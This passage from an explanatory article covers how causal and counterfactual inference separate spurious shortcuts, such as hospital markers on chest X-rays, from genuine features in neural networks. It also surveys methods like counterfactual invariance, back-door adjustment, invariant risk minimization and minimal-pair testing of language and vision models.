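# Counterfactual inference for separating spurious correlations from causal reasoning in deep learning models

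## What makes a dependency in a neural network spurious or causal?

A neural network is a program trained by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the right answers in a large collection of examples. It may reach those answers by using the thing people care about, or something that merely tended to appear alongside it. Researchers can tell these cases apart using causal inference, the study of what happens when someone changes one part of a system. Counterfactual inference is the branch that deals with what would have happened in a single case if one thing had been different. Researchers apply these tools to image classifiers and, more recently, to language models that write out their reasoning.

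Chest X-rays are a well-studied example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

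A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. (AUC is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When the Mount Sinai and NIH images were tested separately, its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai and 0.733 on NIH. Identifying which hospital an image came from doesn't help a network rank patients within one hospital, but it helps a lot when the two are combined, because ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-ray, gives an AUC of 0.861.

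Zech and colleagues trained a separate network only to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps showed that it responded strongly to a small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to tell left from right. The marker was hardly necessary, since most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source.

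The heat maps came from the hospital-naming network, so they do not show that the pneumonia network used the marker. This detail is often lost. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, cites the work as showing that pneumonia networks often depend on metal tokens. The original study has better evidence that the pneumonia networkIused hospital identity in general. Zech and colleagues built five artificial training groups, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on familiar hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the last figure is rough, but all four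 unbalanced groups produced higher scores on familiar hospitals and lower scores in Indiana than the balanced group did.

### The vocabulary, on the X-ray example

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. A simple one for the X-rays has four:

- Hospital = noise
- Pneumonia = f(Hospital, noise)
- Shadow on the lung = g(Pneumonia, noise)
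- Marker = h(Hospital, noise)

Each equation has its own noise term. This exogenous noise stands for everything the model leaves out, such as a patient's immune system or a technician's habits. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, describe the underlying picture as deterministic: the equations fix everything, and randomness enters only because nobody observes some of the inputs. A causal graph is the same model as a diagram, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect:

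Marker ← Hospital → Pneumonia → Shadow

Hospital is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other. It is linked to pneumonia through differences in patients and labeling, not by causing the disease. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and the software that turned Mount Sinai's written reports into labels was also more likely to label a case positive. The shadow is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on its effect, because pneumonia changes the image by producing the shadow.

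The link between marker and pneumonia is a spurious correlation, meaning an association between a feature and the right answer that would no longer hold if the circumstances producing it changed. If Mount Sinai's inpatients were sent to NIH, the marker would no longer predict pneumonia. A spurious correlation is called a shortcut if a trained model uses it to produce its output. Data can contain many spurious correlations that a particular network ignores, and these are not shortcuts for that network.

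Confounding is the textbook source of spurious correlations, but they can also arise without a common cause, when a disease leads to another visible feature in the image. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so drains are common in X-rays of collapsed lungs. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) cites an earlier study in which a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Untreated patients most need the diagnosis, so the network performs worst where it would be most useful. The gap was only 0.840 to 0.812 when Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and medical text. However, their drain labels were unreliable. Of five images they inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but visibly contained one.

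### Association, intervention, counterfactual

If the marker on each image in the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data always reveals the hospital, someone who sees a Mount Sinai marker should put the chance of pneumonia at 34.2%. This probability reflects association, which is what observing one thing implies about another.

Now suppose a technician puts a Mount Sinai marker on every patient at both hospitals. The chance of pneumonia among patients with that marker becomes the overall rate in the pool, 15,868 cases in 154,516 images, or about 10%. This is an intervention, written do(Marker = Mount Sinai). An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes, so the arrow from Hospital to Marker disappears from the graph and all the others stay. The gap between 34% and 10% is the spurious part of the association. In this graph the whole association is spurious, because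 putting an NIH marker on everyone would also give 10%.

A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. Suppose a patient had pneumonia and the technician used a Mount Sinai marker. A counterfactual question is whether she would still have had pneumonia if the technician had used the other marker, and the answer is yes. Kaddour and colleagues arrange the three kinds of question as a ladder, where data sufficient to answer one kind are generally not enough to answer the kinds above it. Observing patients does not generally reveal what an intervention would do, and even a perfect experiment on a population may not reveal what would have happened to a given member of it.

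The arithmetic is easiest to see in a model with one equation:

Y = 2X + U

Here U is noise that averages 0 and does not depend on X. Suppose we observe X = 1 and Y = 3. What would Y have been if X had been 0?

1. Infer the noise. Since 3 = 2 × 1 + U, this case had U = 1. The usual name for this step is abduction.
2. Change the variable. Set X to 0 and leave the equation for Y alone. This is the action step.
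3. Recompute. With the same noise, Y = 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. This is prediction.

Under the intervention do(X = 0), Y averages 0 because the calculation skips the inference about U. The counterfactual value is 1 because this case was unusual and would have stayed so. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) connects the steps to the ladder of causation. Without the action step, the procedure answers questions about association, and without the abduction step, it answers questions about interventions. It needs both to answer counterfactual questions.

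The standard counterfactual method depends on carrying the noise over from the actual case to the imagined one, but nobody observes that noise. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the method as one in which the two cases share their background conditions and only the causal laws change. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, uses the three steps to define a counterfactual within an SCM and warns that the answer depends strongly on how the noise enters the equations.

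A small variation shows how strongly. Let X be 0 or 1, and let U be +1 or −1 with equal chance. Compare the equation above with

Y = 2X + (1 − 2X)U

Two models can predict the same results for every possible experiment and still imply different counterfactuals. With X = 1, both equations make Y equal to 1 or 3 with equal probability. With X = 0, both make it −1 or 1 with equal probability. No experiment that sets X and records Y could therefore distinguish them. But if X = 1 and Y = 3, the second equation implies that U = −1, so Y would have been −1 with X = 0, whereas the first equation gives 1.

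### The world's graph and the model's graph

The X-ray graph above describes how patients, markers and shadows came about, and does not include the neural network. A different graph describes the network's computation, with an arrow to the output score from every part of the input image that affects it. The two graphs need not match, and much confusion in this field comes from treating them as the same.

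A shortcut causes the model's output but does not cause the correct answer. If a network has learned to use the marker, its causal graph has an arrow from Marker to Score, even though the world's causal graph has no arrow from Marker to Pneumonia. The term "non-causal feature" is therefore accurate only about the marker's relation to the patient's disease.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested directly whether the left-right markers on X-rays affect a network's predictions. They trained networks on the kind of data then common in published work, with X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of patients without COVID-19, many of whom had other chest diseases, from another. Then they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker more typical of COVID-19 images raised the predicted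 odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The swap is an intervention on the model's graph that leaves the patient's infection status unchanged. It establishes that the marker influences the prediction, whereas heat maps of a network trained to identify hospitals could only suggest such an influence.

A feature can fail to cause the right answer without being a shortcut. For example, pneumonia causes a shadow on the lung, not the other way around. A network can reasonably rely on the shadow because pneumonia produces it in Indiana as well as in New York, whereas the marker's link to the disease depends on which patients each hospital admits. If the right answer is defined as what a radiologist wrote in the report, as it was for most of these images, then the shadow does cause it, because the radiologist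 wrote the report after seeing the shadow. Deciding which features a model may use therefore requires a causal graph of the task, and the conditions for removing a shortcut depend on that graph.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) formalizes the separation by distinguishing an object's true features from the values fed into the algorithm. Normally the two coincide, but in an experiment the analyst changes the input value and leaves the object as it was. This requires knowing only that inputs cause the output, which is true by construction, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. Experiments on a model are therefore far easier than experiments on patients.

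They also show what goes wrong when an analyst ignores the distinction. Their toy example has two inputs, marker and shadow, that are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise. The algorithm outputs the marker's value as its score, so the average score is ½. An image with both features present scores 1, and the analyst wants to divide the extra ½ between them. The Shapley value does this by averaging what each feature adds over the possible orders of adding them.

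If the analyst fills in a missing feature with what usually accompanies the other one, seeing a shadow predicts a marker, which predicts a score of 1. The shadow then gets credit for ¼, even though the network never reads it. If the analyst instead sets the shadow by intervention and lets the marker vary as it does in the data overall, the shadow gets 0 and the marker gets the whole ½. An analyst using the first calculation could conclude that a network that reads only the marker was relying on the lungs to a fair degree.

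*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither calculation is correct in general, and that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to describe the model or the data. Finding shortcuts requires describing the model.

The same distinction applies to the word "counterfactual". *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) contrasts counterfactuals in causal inference, which concern outcomes in the world, with those used to explain AI systems, which concern a prediction. In one of its examples, a hiring system would have changed its prediction from "rejected" to "invited" if the applicant's résumé had included Python and AI. Even if this is true of the system, it doesn't show whether learning Python would make the applicant better at the job.

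### Text, one token at a time

For a language model, the computation that leads to an answer is longer, because the model runs many times to produce one reply. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it could add next. A sampling procedure draws one, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. Kaddour and colleagues write the general form of such a step-by-step model as a product, here for a text of T tokens:

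P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

In an SCM of this process, the random draws are part of the exogenous noise. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes in this way before its final answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one. When asked for 17 × 24, a model might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68" and then "408". Once the model has written 340 and 68, they are part of the input for everything that follows, so the chain of thought can act as a mediator between the question and the answer. But the question is also still in the input, so the model could compute 408 directly from it without using the written steps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the scientific interpretation as far from settled, even as reasoning models win gold medals at the International Mathematical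 Olympiad and solve open research problems.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the feature

Two networks might score X-rays by different features, one by the lung shadow and the other by the marker. If the shadow and marker always appear together in the test images, the networks give identical outputs and therefore have equal accuracy. A larger test set of the same kind would not distinguish them; that requires images in which one feature appears without the other. Similarly, a language model can reach the correct answer "408" through a sound derivation or a lucky cue in the prompt, so correct final answers alone don't establish which it used.

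Real data are messier than this, but the usual way of testing tends to make spurious dependencies hard to detect. Developers train a network on part of their data and test it on the rest, so both parts come from the same hospitals and contain the same correlations. This problem differs from overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. All of Zech and colleagues' figures come from images the networks had never seen.

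Training also does not push a network away from a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues note that standard training minimises the average error, regardless of which feature reduces it, and that networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. A metal marker is a much simpler pattern than pneumonia, so a network will tend to learn the marker first if using it lowers the error.

Testing a network at a new hospital helps expose spurious dependencies. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on the mixed-source data lost half their predictive performance on images from elsewhere. Some of the remaining performance was also spurious, because the networks relied on how patients were positioned, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Testing at a new hospital cannot detect a shortcut that also works there. Performance scores sometimes fail to reveal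 shortcuts. In *Mask of Truth*, experiments that covered parts of medical images produced strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, while the performance figures for detecting glaucoma in eye photographs showed no sign of one.

Newer and larger models have this problem too. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to X-rays that had shown none, and tested several current models on the edited images. One of them, Ark+, had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 for six findings on a standard NIH collection. Adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every finding, by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of that increase may be justified, because radiologists often saw an enlarged heart in the edited images, even though the generator had not been prompted to add one.

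Inspecting a network's internals does not always show whether a dependency is spurious or causal. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied an attention head, a component that controls which parts of an image feed into the next stage of computation. The head concentrated on text in the corner in 62% of 200 chest X-rays, and painting over the text shifted some of its attention back to the lungs. But when they switched the head off in a diagnostic model, predictions changed about as often for the affected images (4.9%) as for the others (5.2%). When they also switched off two more suspect heads, predictions changed for 9.8% of the affected images and 11.7% of the others.

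Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text signal in many places, so the shortcut still works after a few are removed. That may be right, but the results fit equally well with a model that detects the text without using it in the diagnosis, in which case there is no shortcut to remove. The painting-over experiment measured attention, which doesn't establish whether the text affects the diagnosis. Comparing the diagnoses before and after painting over the text would be a more direct test.

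## Which dependencies does a causal graph of the task allow?

Experiments on a network can reveal which features it uses, but which ones it should use depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sorting photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds do appear in front of water more often, so the background carries some information about the bird even outside the dataset. The background is still a spurious feature if the aim is to recognize a bird by its body, but if the aim were to sort birds by habitat, it would be relevant and the body would be spurious. Other correlations exist only because of how someone gathered the data, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird photographs and none of the landbird photographs.

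### The direction of the arrow

Let X be the input, Y the right answer and Z an attribute that should not affect the prediction. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) study two causal graphs that differ in the direction of the arrow between X and Y.

A task is causal if the input causes the answer. For example, shoppers read a product review (X) and vote on whether it was helpful (Y), and an analyst wants to predict the votes in a way that doesn't depend on whether the review is positive or negative (Z). A task is anti-causal if the answer causes the input. For example, someone decides on a star rating for a film (Y), then writes a review (X) to explain it. The film's genre (Z) also affects the text, because reviews of comedies name comedy actors, and a model can learn to use those names to predict the rating.

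Researchers disagree about which direction is more common. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) say that most machine learning tasks are anti-causal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue between two students. One objects that image classification is causal, since people write the label after seeing the image, as radiologists did for most of the X-rays above. The other replies that an X-ray's label might instead come from a biopsy, which could make the task anti-causal.

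Z and Y may also correlate because of confounding or selection. Confounding occurs if, for example, book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers and book buyers are also more likely to mark reviews as helpful. Selection occurs when a case's chance of entering the dataset depends on both Y and Z. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will look like a sign of quality.

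### Counterfactual invariance

A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if changing Z alone never changes its prediction:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

Here X(z) is the input that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Ordinary data never contain both versions of one case, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that an analyst can check without them. An invariant predictor must satisfy the following, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "among cases with the same":

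- Anti-causal task: f(X) ⊥ Z | Y
- Causal task with confounding but no selection: f(X) ⊥ Z
- Causal task with selection but no confounding: f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided that the part of the input Z does not affect contains everything useful for predicting Y once Z is known

Selection and confounding lead to different conditions because selection on Y and Z changes how many cases of each combination reach the dataset, but not the distribution of inputs within each combination.

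The invented counts below show why the graph matters. One predictor flags an X-ray as pneumonia if it has a lung shadow, regardless of the hospital marker. The other flags a review as helpful if it is detailed, regardless of whether it is positive. Both are counterfactually invariant, because markers don't cause shadows and, in this example, sentiment doesn't affect detail.

| Predictor and group | Flagged, of all cases | Flagged, of true positives | Flagged, of true negatives |
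|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, Mount Sinai marker | 310 of 1,000 (31%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Shadow, NIH marker | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Detail, positive review | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 400 of 600 (67%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Detail, negative review | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |

True positives here are patients who have pneumonia, or reviews that voters found helpful. The shadow predictor flags sick patients at the same rate at both hospitals, and does the same for healthy patients, but it flags more people at Mount Sinai because more people there are sick. The detail predictor flags the same share of positive and negative reviews overall, but different shares among reviews with the same vote outcome. Each predictor meets the condition for its own graph and violates the condition for the other graph.

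Developers can add a penalty for violating either condition to the training error, so that training also reduces the difference between groups. Suppose a developer applies the wrong penalty to the X-rays and pushes for equal overall rates. The network could satisfy the penalty by flagging 140 more NIH patients who have no shadow, but it would need the marker to identify those patients, so the penalty would reward the shortcut it was meant to remove. The network could also satisfy the penalty by ignoring the image altogether, which would remove the shortcut but leave the network unable to diagnose patients.

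Veitch and colleagues saw both kinds of damage when they trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on Amazon reviews. In one anti-causal task, they planted a spurious signal by altering the words "the" and "a". Reversing the signal changed only 1.4% of predicted labels with the matching penalty, but at least 2.8% with the mismatched penalty, and strong versions of the mismatched penalty badly reduced accuracy. In another anti-causal task, the model had to predict whether a product carried the "Clothing" tag, and they tested it by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than a model with no penalty.

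Meeting the right condition still does not guarantee invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an example with two fair coins, Z and U. The output is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Whatever Z is, the output is 1 half the time, so the output and Z are independent. But turning over Z always changes the output. They prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing Z would change the prediction. The conditions compare groups, while invariance concerns individual cases. Passing a check is therefore only weak evidence of invariance, although failing one rules it out. In the Amazon experiments, the matching penalty did make models less sensitive to edits, which is encouraging, but the result covers only those models and those edits.

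Requiring invariance can also exclude useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer review, and readers might find it more helpful because it is longer. Length is then a mediator between sentiment and votes. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment cannot use length, even though length could help predict votes on every website. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on the application.

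### Back-door adjustment

Sometimes a feature really does affect the answer and a confounder exaggerates the effect. Back-door adjustment separates the two. If S is a suitable set of variables, then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y | X = x, S = s) × P(S = s)

The formula averages the rate of Y across the groups defined by S, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. Here X is a single feature, not the whole input.

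Suppose there are 1,000 book reviews, 800 of them detailed, and 1,000 clothing reviews, 200 of them detailed. Voters find 80% of the detailed book reviews helpful and 60% of the brief ones. For clothing, they find 40% of the detailed reviews helpful and 20% of the brief ones.

- Observed: 720 of the 1,000 detailed reviews are helpful (640 + 80), and 280 of the 1,000 brief ones (120 + 160). The gap is 44 percentage points.
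- Adjusted: ½ × 80% + ½ × 40% = 60% for detailed reviews, and ½ × 60% + ½ × 20% = 40% for brief ones. The gap is 20 points.

So if product type is the only confounder, detail raises the helpful rate by 20 points, and the other 24 points arise because detailed reviews are mostly about books.

That "if" is the method's identifying assumption, which Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, lists as the absence of unmeasured confounders. No amount of data on detail, votes and product type can confirm it. Adjusting for more variables isn't always safer. The graphical rule that Fawkes and Evans restate forbids adjusting for anything downstream of a variable on the causal path. If detail earns votes partly by making reviews longer, adjusting for length would remove part of the real effect.

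The formula also requires every combination of marker and hospital to occur in the data. If Mount Sinai's marker never appears on an NIH image, the data contain no pneumonia rate for that combination. The earlier conclusion that moving markers does not change pneumonia then comes entirely from the graph.

### Learning from several environments

Nobody can write down a graph of all the variables for an image made of thousands of pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to avoid needing such a graph. IRM uses training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass is strong, but its instability suggests that a model should not rely on it.

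Their simplest example has a cause and an effect of the answer:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Predicting Y from both variables gives coefficients of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, which are about 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when it is 20. Ordinary training therefore relies almost entirely on X₂, the effect, because it is the less noisy predictor. If someone then sets X₂ to a million, the resulting predictions are absurd, while predictions from X₁ alone still work.

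IRM looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one and the same classifier on top of it is the best possible in every training environment. That is hard to compute, so the practical version minimizes

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. The slope shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce that error, and λ sets how much weight the slope gets.

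To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 another, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and colored the images. Color agreed with the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. A network trained the ordinary way classified 87.4% of training images correctly, but only 17.1% of test images. With IRM, accuracy was 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, where a network given grayscale images reached 73.0%.

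This result was impressive, but IRM has not held up well as a general method. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the colored digits to two bits, one for shape and one for color, and made shape the more reliable of the two in training. When the correlation between color and label reversed at test time, the ideal version of IRM had a loss of 0.18 and ordinary training 0.28. The practical version had a loss of 0.38 because it relied on color even more than ordinary training did. It checks only whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the loss, a weaker requirement than the original, and in cases like this even infinitely many training environments don't close the gap between the two versions.

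IRM can also fail because there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that when the features mix linearly, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions of environment-dependent features. Images may have many such dimensions, and few projects have data from that many hospitals. In the non-linear case, a predictor can look nearly perfect by IRM's standard and still behave like an ordinary one when the test data differ enough from the training data. Fokoué states that IRM recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough, but the two-bit example seems to conflict with this for the version of IRM that people actually run.

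A spurious feature's link to the answer must also differ between at least some of the environments. Otherwise the feature looks invariant, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Invari
ant predictors also have a limitation when some causes of the answer are unobserved. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) finds that they often do worse than ordinary predictors in this case, because they discard features that stand in for the missing causes.

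*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new environments, under equal conditions, and none of the eight did better on average. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports later results from the same benchmark, in which ordinary training averages 70.9% and IRM 70.6%. Even on colored digits, IRM leads by only half a point.

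Reasoning tasks add a further difficulty because their training data rarely come sorted into environments. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng (2026) constructs environments from sets of problems that share the same logical structure.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume an agent that already copes with changes in its environment and ask what it must have learned.

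A simple example illustrates the proof. An agent that knows nothing about a patient bets on whether the patient has pneumonia, and wins if it is right. Let q be the chance of pneumonia. Suppose that with probability p an outside intervention gives the patient pneumonia, and otherwise nothing changes. The chance becomes p + (1 − p)q, and an optimal agent switches its bet to pneumonia when this passes ½. If an observer sees the switch at p = 3/8, then q must be 0.2. The observer can then repeat this with everyone vaccinated, and if the switching point moves, vaccination affects pneumonia. With enough such mixtures of interventions, an observer can recover the whole causal graph, with its probabilities, for every variable that influences the agent's payoff.

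The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent makes optimal decisions under all mixtures of "local" interventions, which change a variable's value without reference to other variables. The agent may know which change has occurred.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. Diagnosis fits this, but treatment does not.
- Some change in the environment would change the best decision.
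- The environment is not one of a vanishingly small set of finely tuned exceptions.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to how far the agent falls short of optimal, as long as that shortfall is small. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such changes.

The theorem reaches a strong conclusion, but only from a very strong premise. A network that does well at three new hospitals has met only a tiny part of the first condition, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has a full causal model. The theorem establishes that the agent's decisions across all the changes contain the same information as a causal model, but it doesn't locate such a model inside the network. It also offers no shortcut in training, because an agent cannot learn a graph that its training data leave undetermined.

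### Choosing the graph

Training data usually leave the causal graph undetermined, which is the main objection to everything above. When the 2,000 invented X-ray patients from the table are pooled, 16% have both pneumonia and shadows. If pneumonia causes shadows, that share is 20% × 80%; if shadows cause pneumonia, it is 24% × 67%. Both graphs reproduce every number in the pooled data, and collecting a million more patients would not help to choose between them. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) argues more generally that sampling from a process discards the causal information and that even infinite data cannot restore it. The analyst therefore assumes a graph, and the "right" penalty is right only if that graph is correct.

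One reply is that people often know how their data arose. Veitch and colleagues also used a set of sentence pairs labeled as contradictory or not. Annotators had received each label first and written a sentence to fit it, so the label determined the text (an anti-causal task), though one might expect the reverse. Only the penalty that matched this causal direction improved accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst.

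This is a good reply where such records exist, but it leaves room for dispute over what the graph permits. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), a review of clinical prediction models, describes one approach that allows both causes and consequences of a disease as predictors and another that allows only causes. The second approach would exclude the lung shadow.

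Another reply is to look for invariance without specifying a causal graph. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the ideal gas law holds across experiments although nobody can say which of its quantities causes which, and *Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends a similar view. But a test for invariance already assumes a graph. In the table, 77% of patients with a shadow have pneumonia at Mount Sinai (240 of 310), against 47% at NIH (80 of 170). IRM requires these percentages to match, so it would reject the shadow even though it is the feature a radiologist looks for, while the condition for anti-causal tasks accepts it.

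*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) accordingly treats IRM as assuming one particular graph, and proposes using data from several environments to identify which of a few candidate graphs is correct. This seems the most promising answer so far, though such a method can only choose among the candidates its designers thought of. Richens and Everitt mention that unlabeled inputs from a changed environment, which are easier to obtain, can in principle reveal the direction of the arrow. If a change in the prevalence of pneumonia also changes the prevalence of shadows, the arrow runs from pneumonia to shadow.

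An analyst who can edit the inputs relies less on the causal graph. Swapping the marker on an X-ray directly tests whether the network's prediction changes with the marker, whichever graph is correct, and the edited images can also be used as training data. Someone still has to decide which edits should leave the answer unchanged.

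## Can counterfactual examples expose a shortcut and train it away?

Swapping the marker on an X-ray creates a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one feature. The model's prediction should change if the edit changes the right answer and stay the same if it doesn't, as is the case here. A model with a shortcut will often get one member of the pair right and the other wrong, so the share of pairs where it gets both right can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in average accuracy.

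### Getting both members right

Natural language inference (NLI) is a common testing ground. The model takes a premise and a hypothesis, then predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained a small language model on SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 such examples. It classified 89.4% of new examples correctly. A version given only the hypothesis reached 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

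The hypothesis alone helps predict the label because of how people wrote it. When SNLI's annotators needed a contradiction, many negated the premise, and every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. Román Jaimes therefore had a language model edit the premise so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For "The boys are outside", the edited premise put the boys' trampoline inside. The hypothesis-only model had an accuracy of 49.3% on these pairs, but it got both examples in a pair right 0% of the time because it must predict the same label for both.

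The ordinary model had an accuracy of 81.6% and got both members right in 63.5% of pairs. Román Jaimes takes this gap as evidence that the model is often right for the wrong reasons, but the gap alone is weak evidence, because random mistakes at that accuracy would still leave both right in only about 67% of pairs. The share of pairs with both wrong is more informative. Random mistakes would put it at about 3%, but the reported figures imply only about 0.3%, as one would expect if a cue in the hypothesis pointed to the right answer for one member and the wrong answer for the other.

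Edits that preserve the label can test whether a classifier relies on a suspected cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for cues and the test. A language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests then select the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A second language model rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the label, and a third checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls, the classifier was using the pattern or something else that the edit removed.

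Ten patterns passed the statistical tests on MNLI, an NLI collection with more varied sources than SNLI. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, used six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. This spurious correlation multiplied the odds of its label by about ten in the data, but removing the pattern had no reliable effect on either model, so it was not a shortcut for them.

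The method also found no shortcuts among 13 word patterns in film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. If an edit removes "wonderful" but must keep the review positive, the rest of the review still has to convey the praise.

The edits are the method's weak point. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, six did not keep the right label. When several patterns occurred in one text, the editor removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. The method can also find only cues that fit into a short program, which excludes topic and style.

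### Counting unusual objects

Current models that take both images and text fail clearly on some minimal pairs. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of images, each with an ordinary picture and an edited version that shows an unusual number of some countable part. A rabbit might have four ears, for example. An image generator produced both versions, and people checked that the parts were visible and the count was unambiguous.

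Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human figures come from a majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes, but each person saw the image for only a few seconds.

On altered images, 77% of the models' errors gave the usual count for that object. If the models were just bad at counting, their wrong answers would probably be spread over different numbers. Rabbits in ordinary photographs almost always have two ears, so assuming two would be sensible if the ears were hard to see, but the models relied on this link even when the image plainly showed a different number. Removing a part misled them more often than adding one. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of images with parts removed and 22–36% of images with parts added.

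Ranking the models by their scores on the ordinary images alone would have been misleading. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest on those images (96.9%) but got 47.5% on the altered ones, well behind the open-weight Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried four ways to reduce the gap, and each helped only a little:

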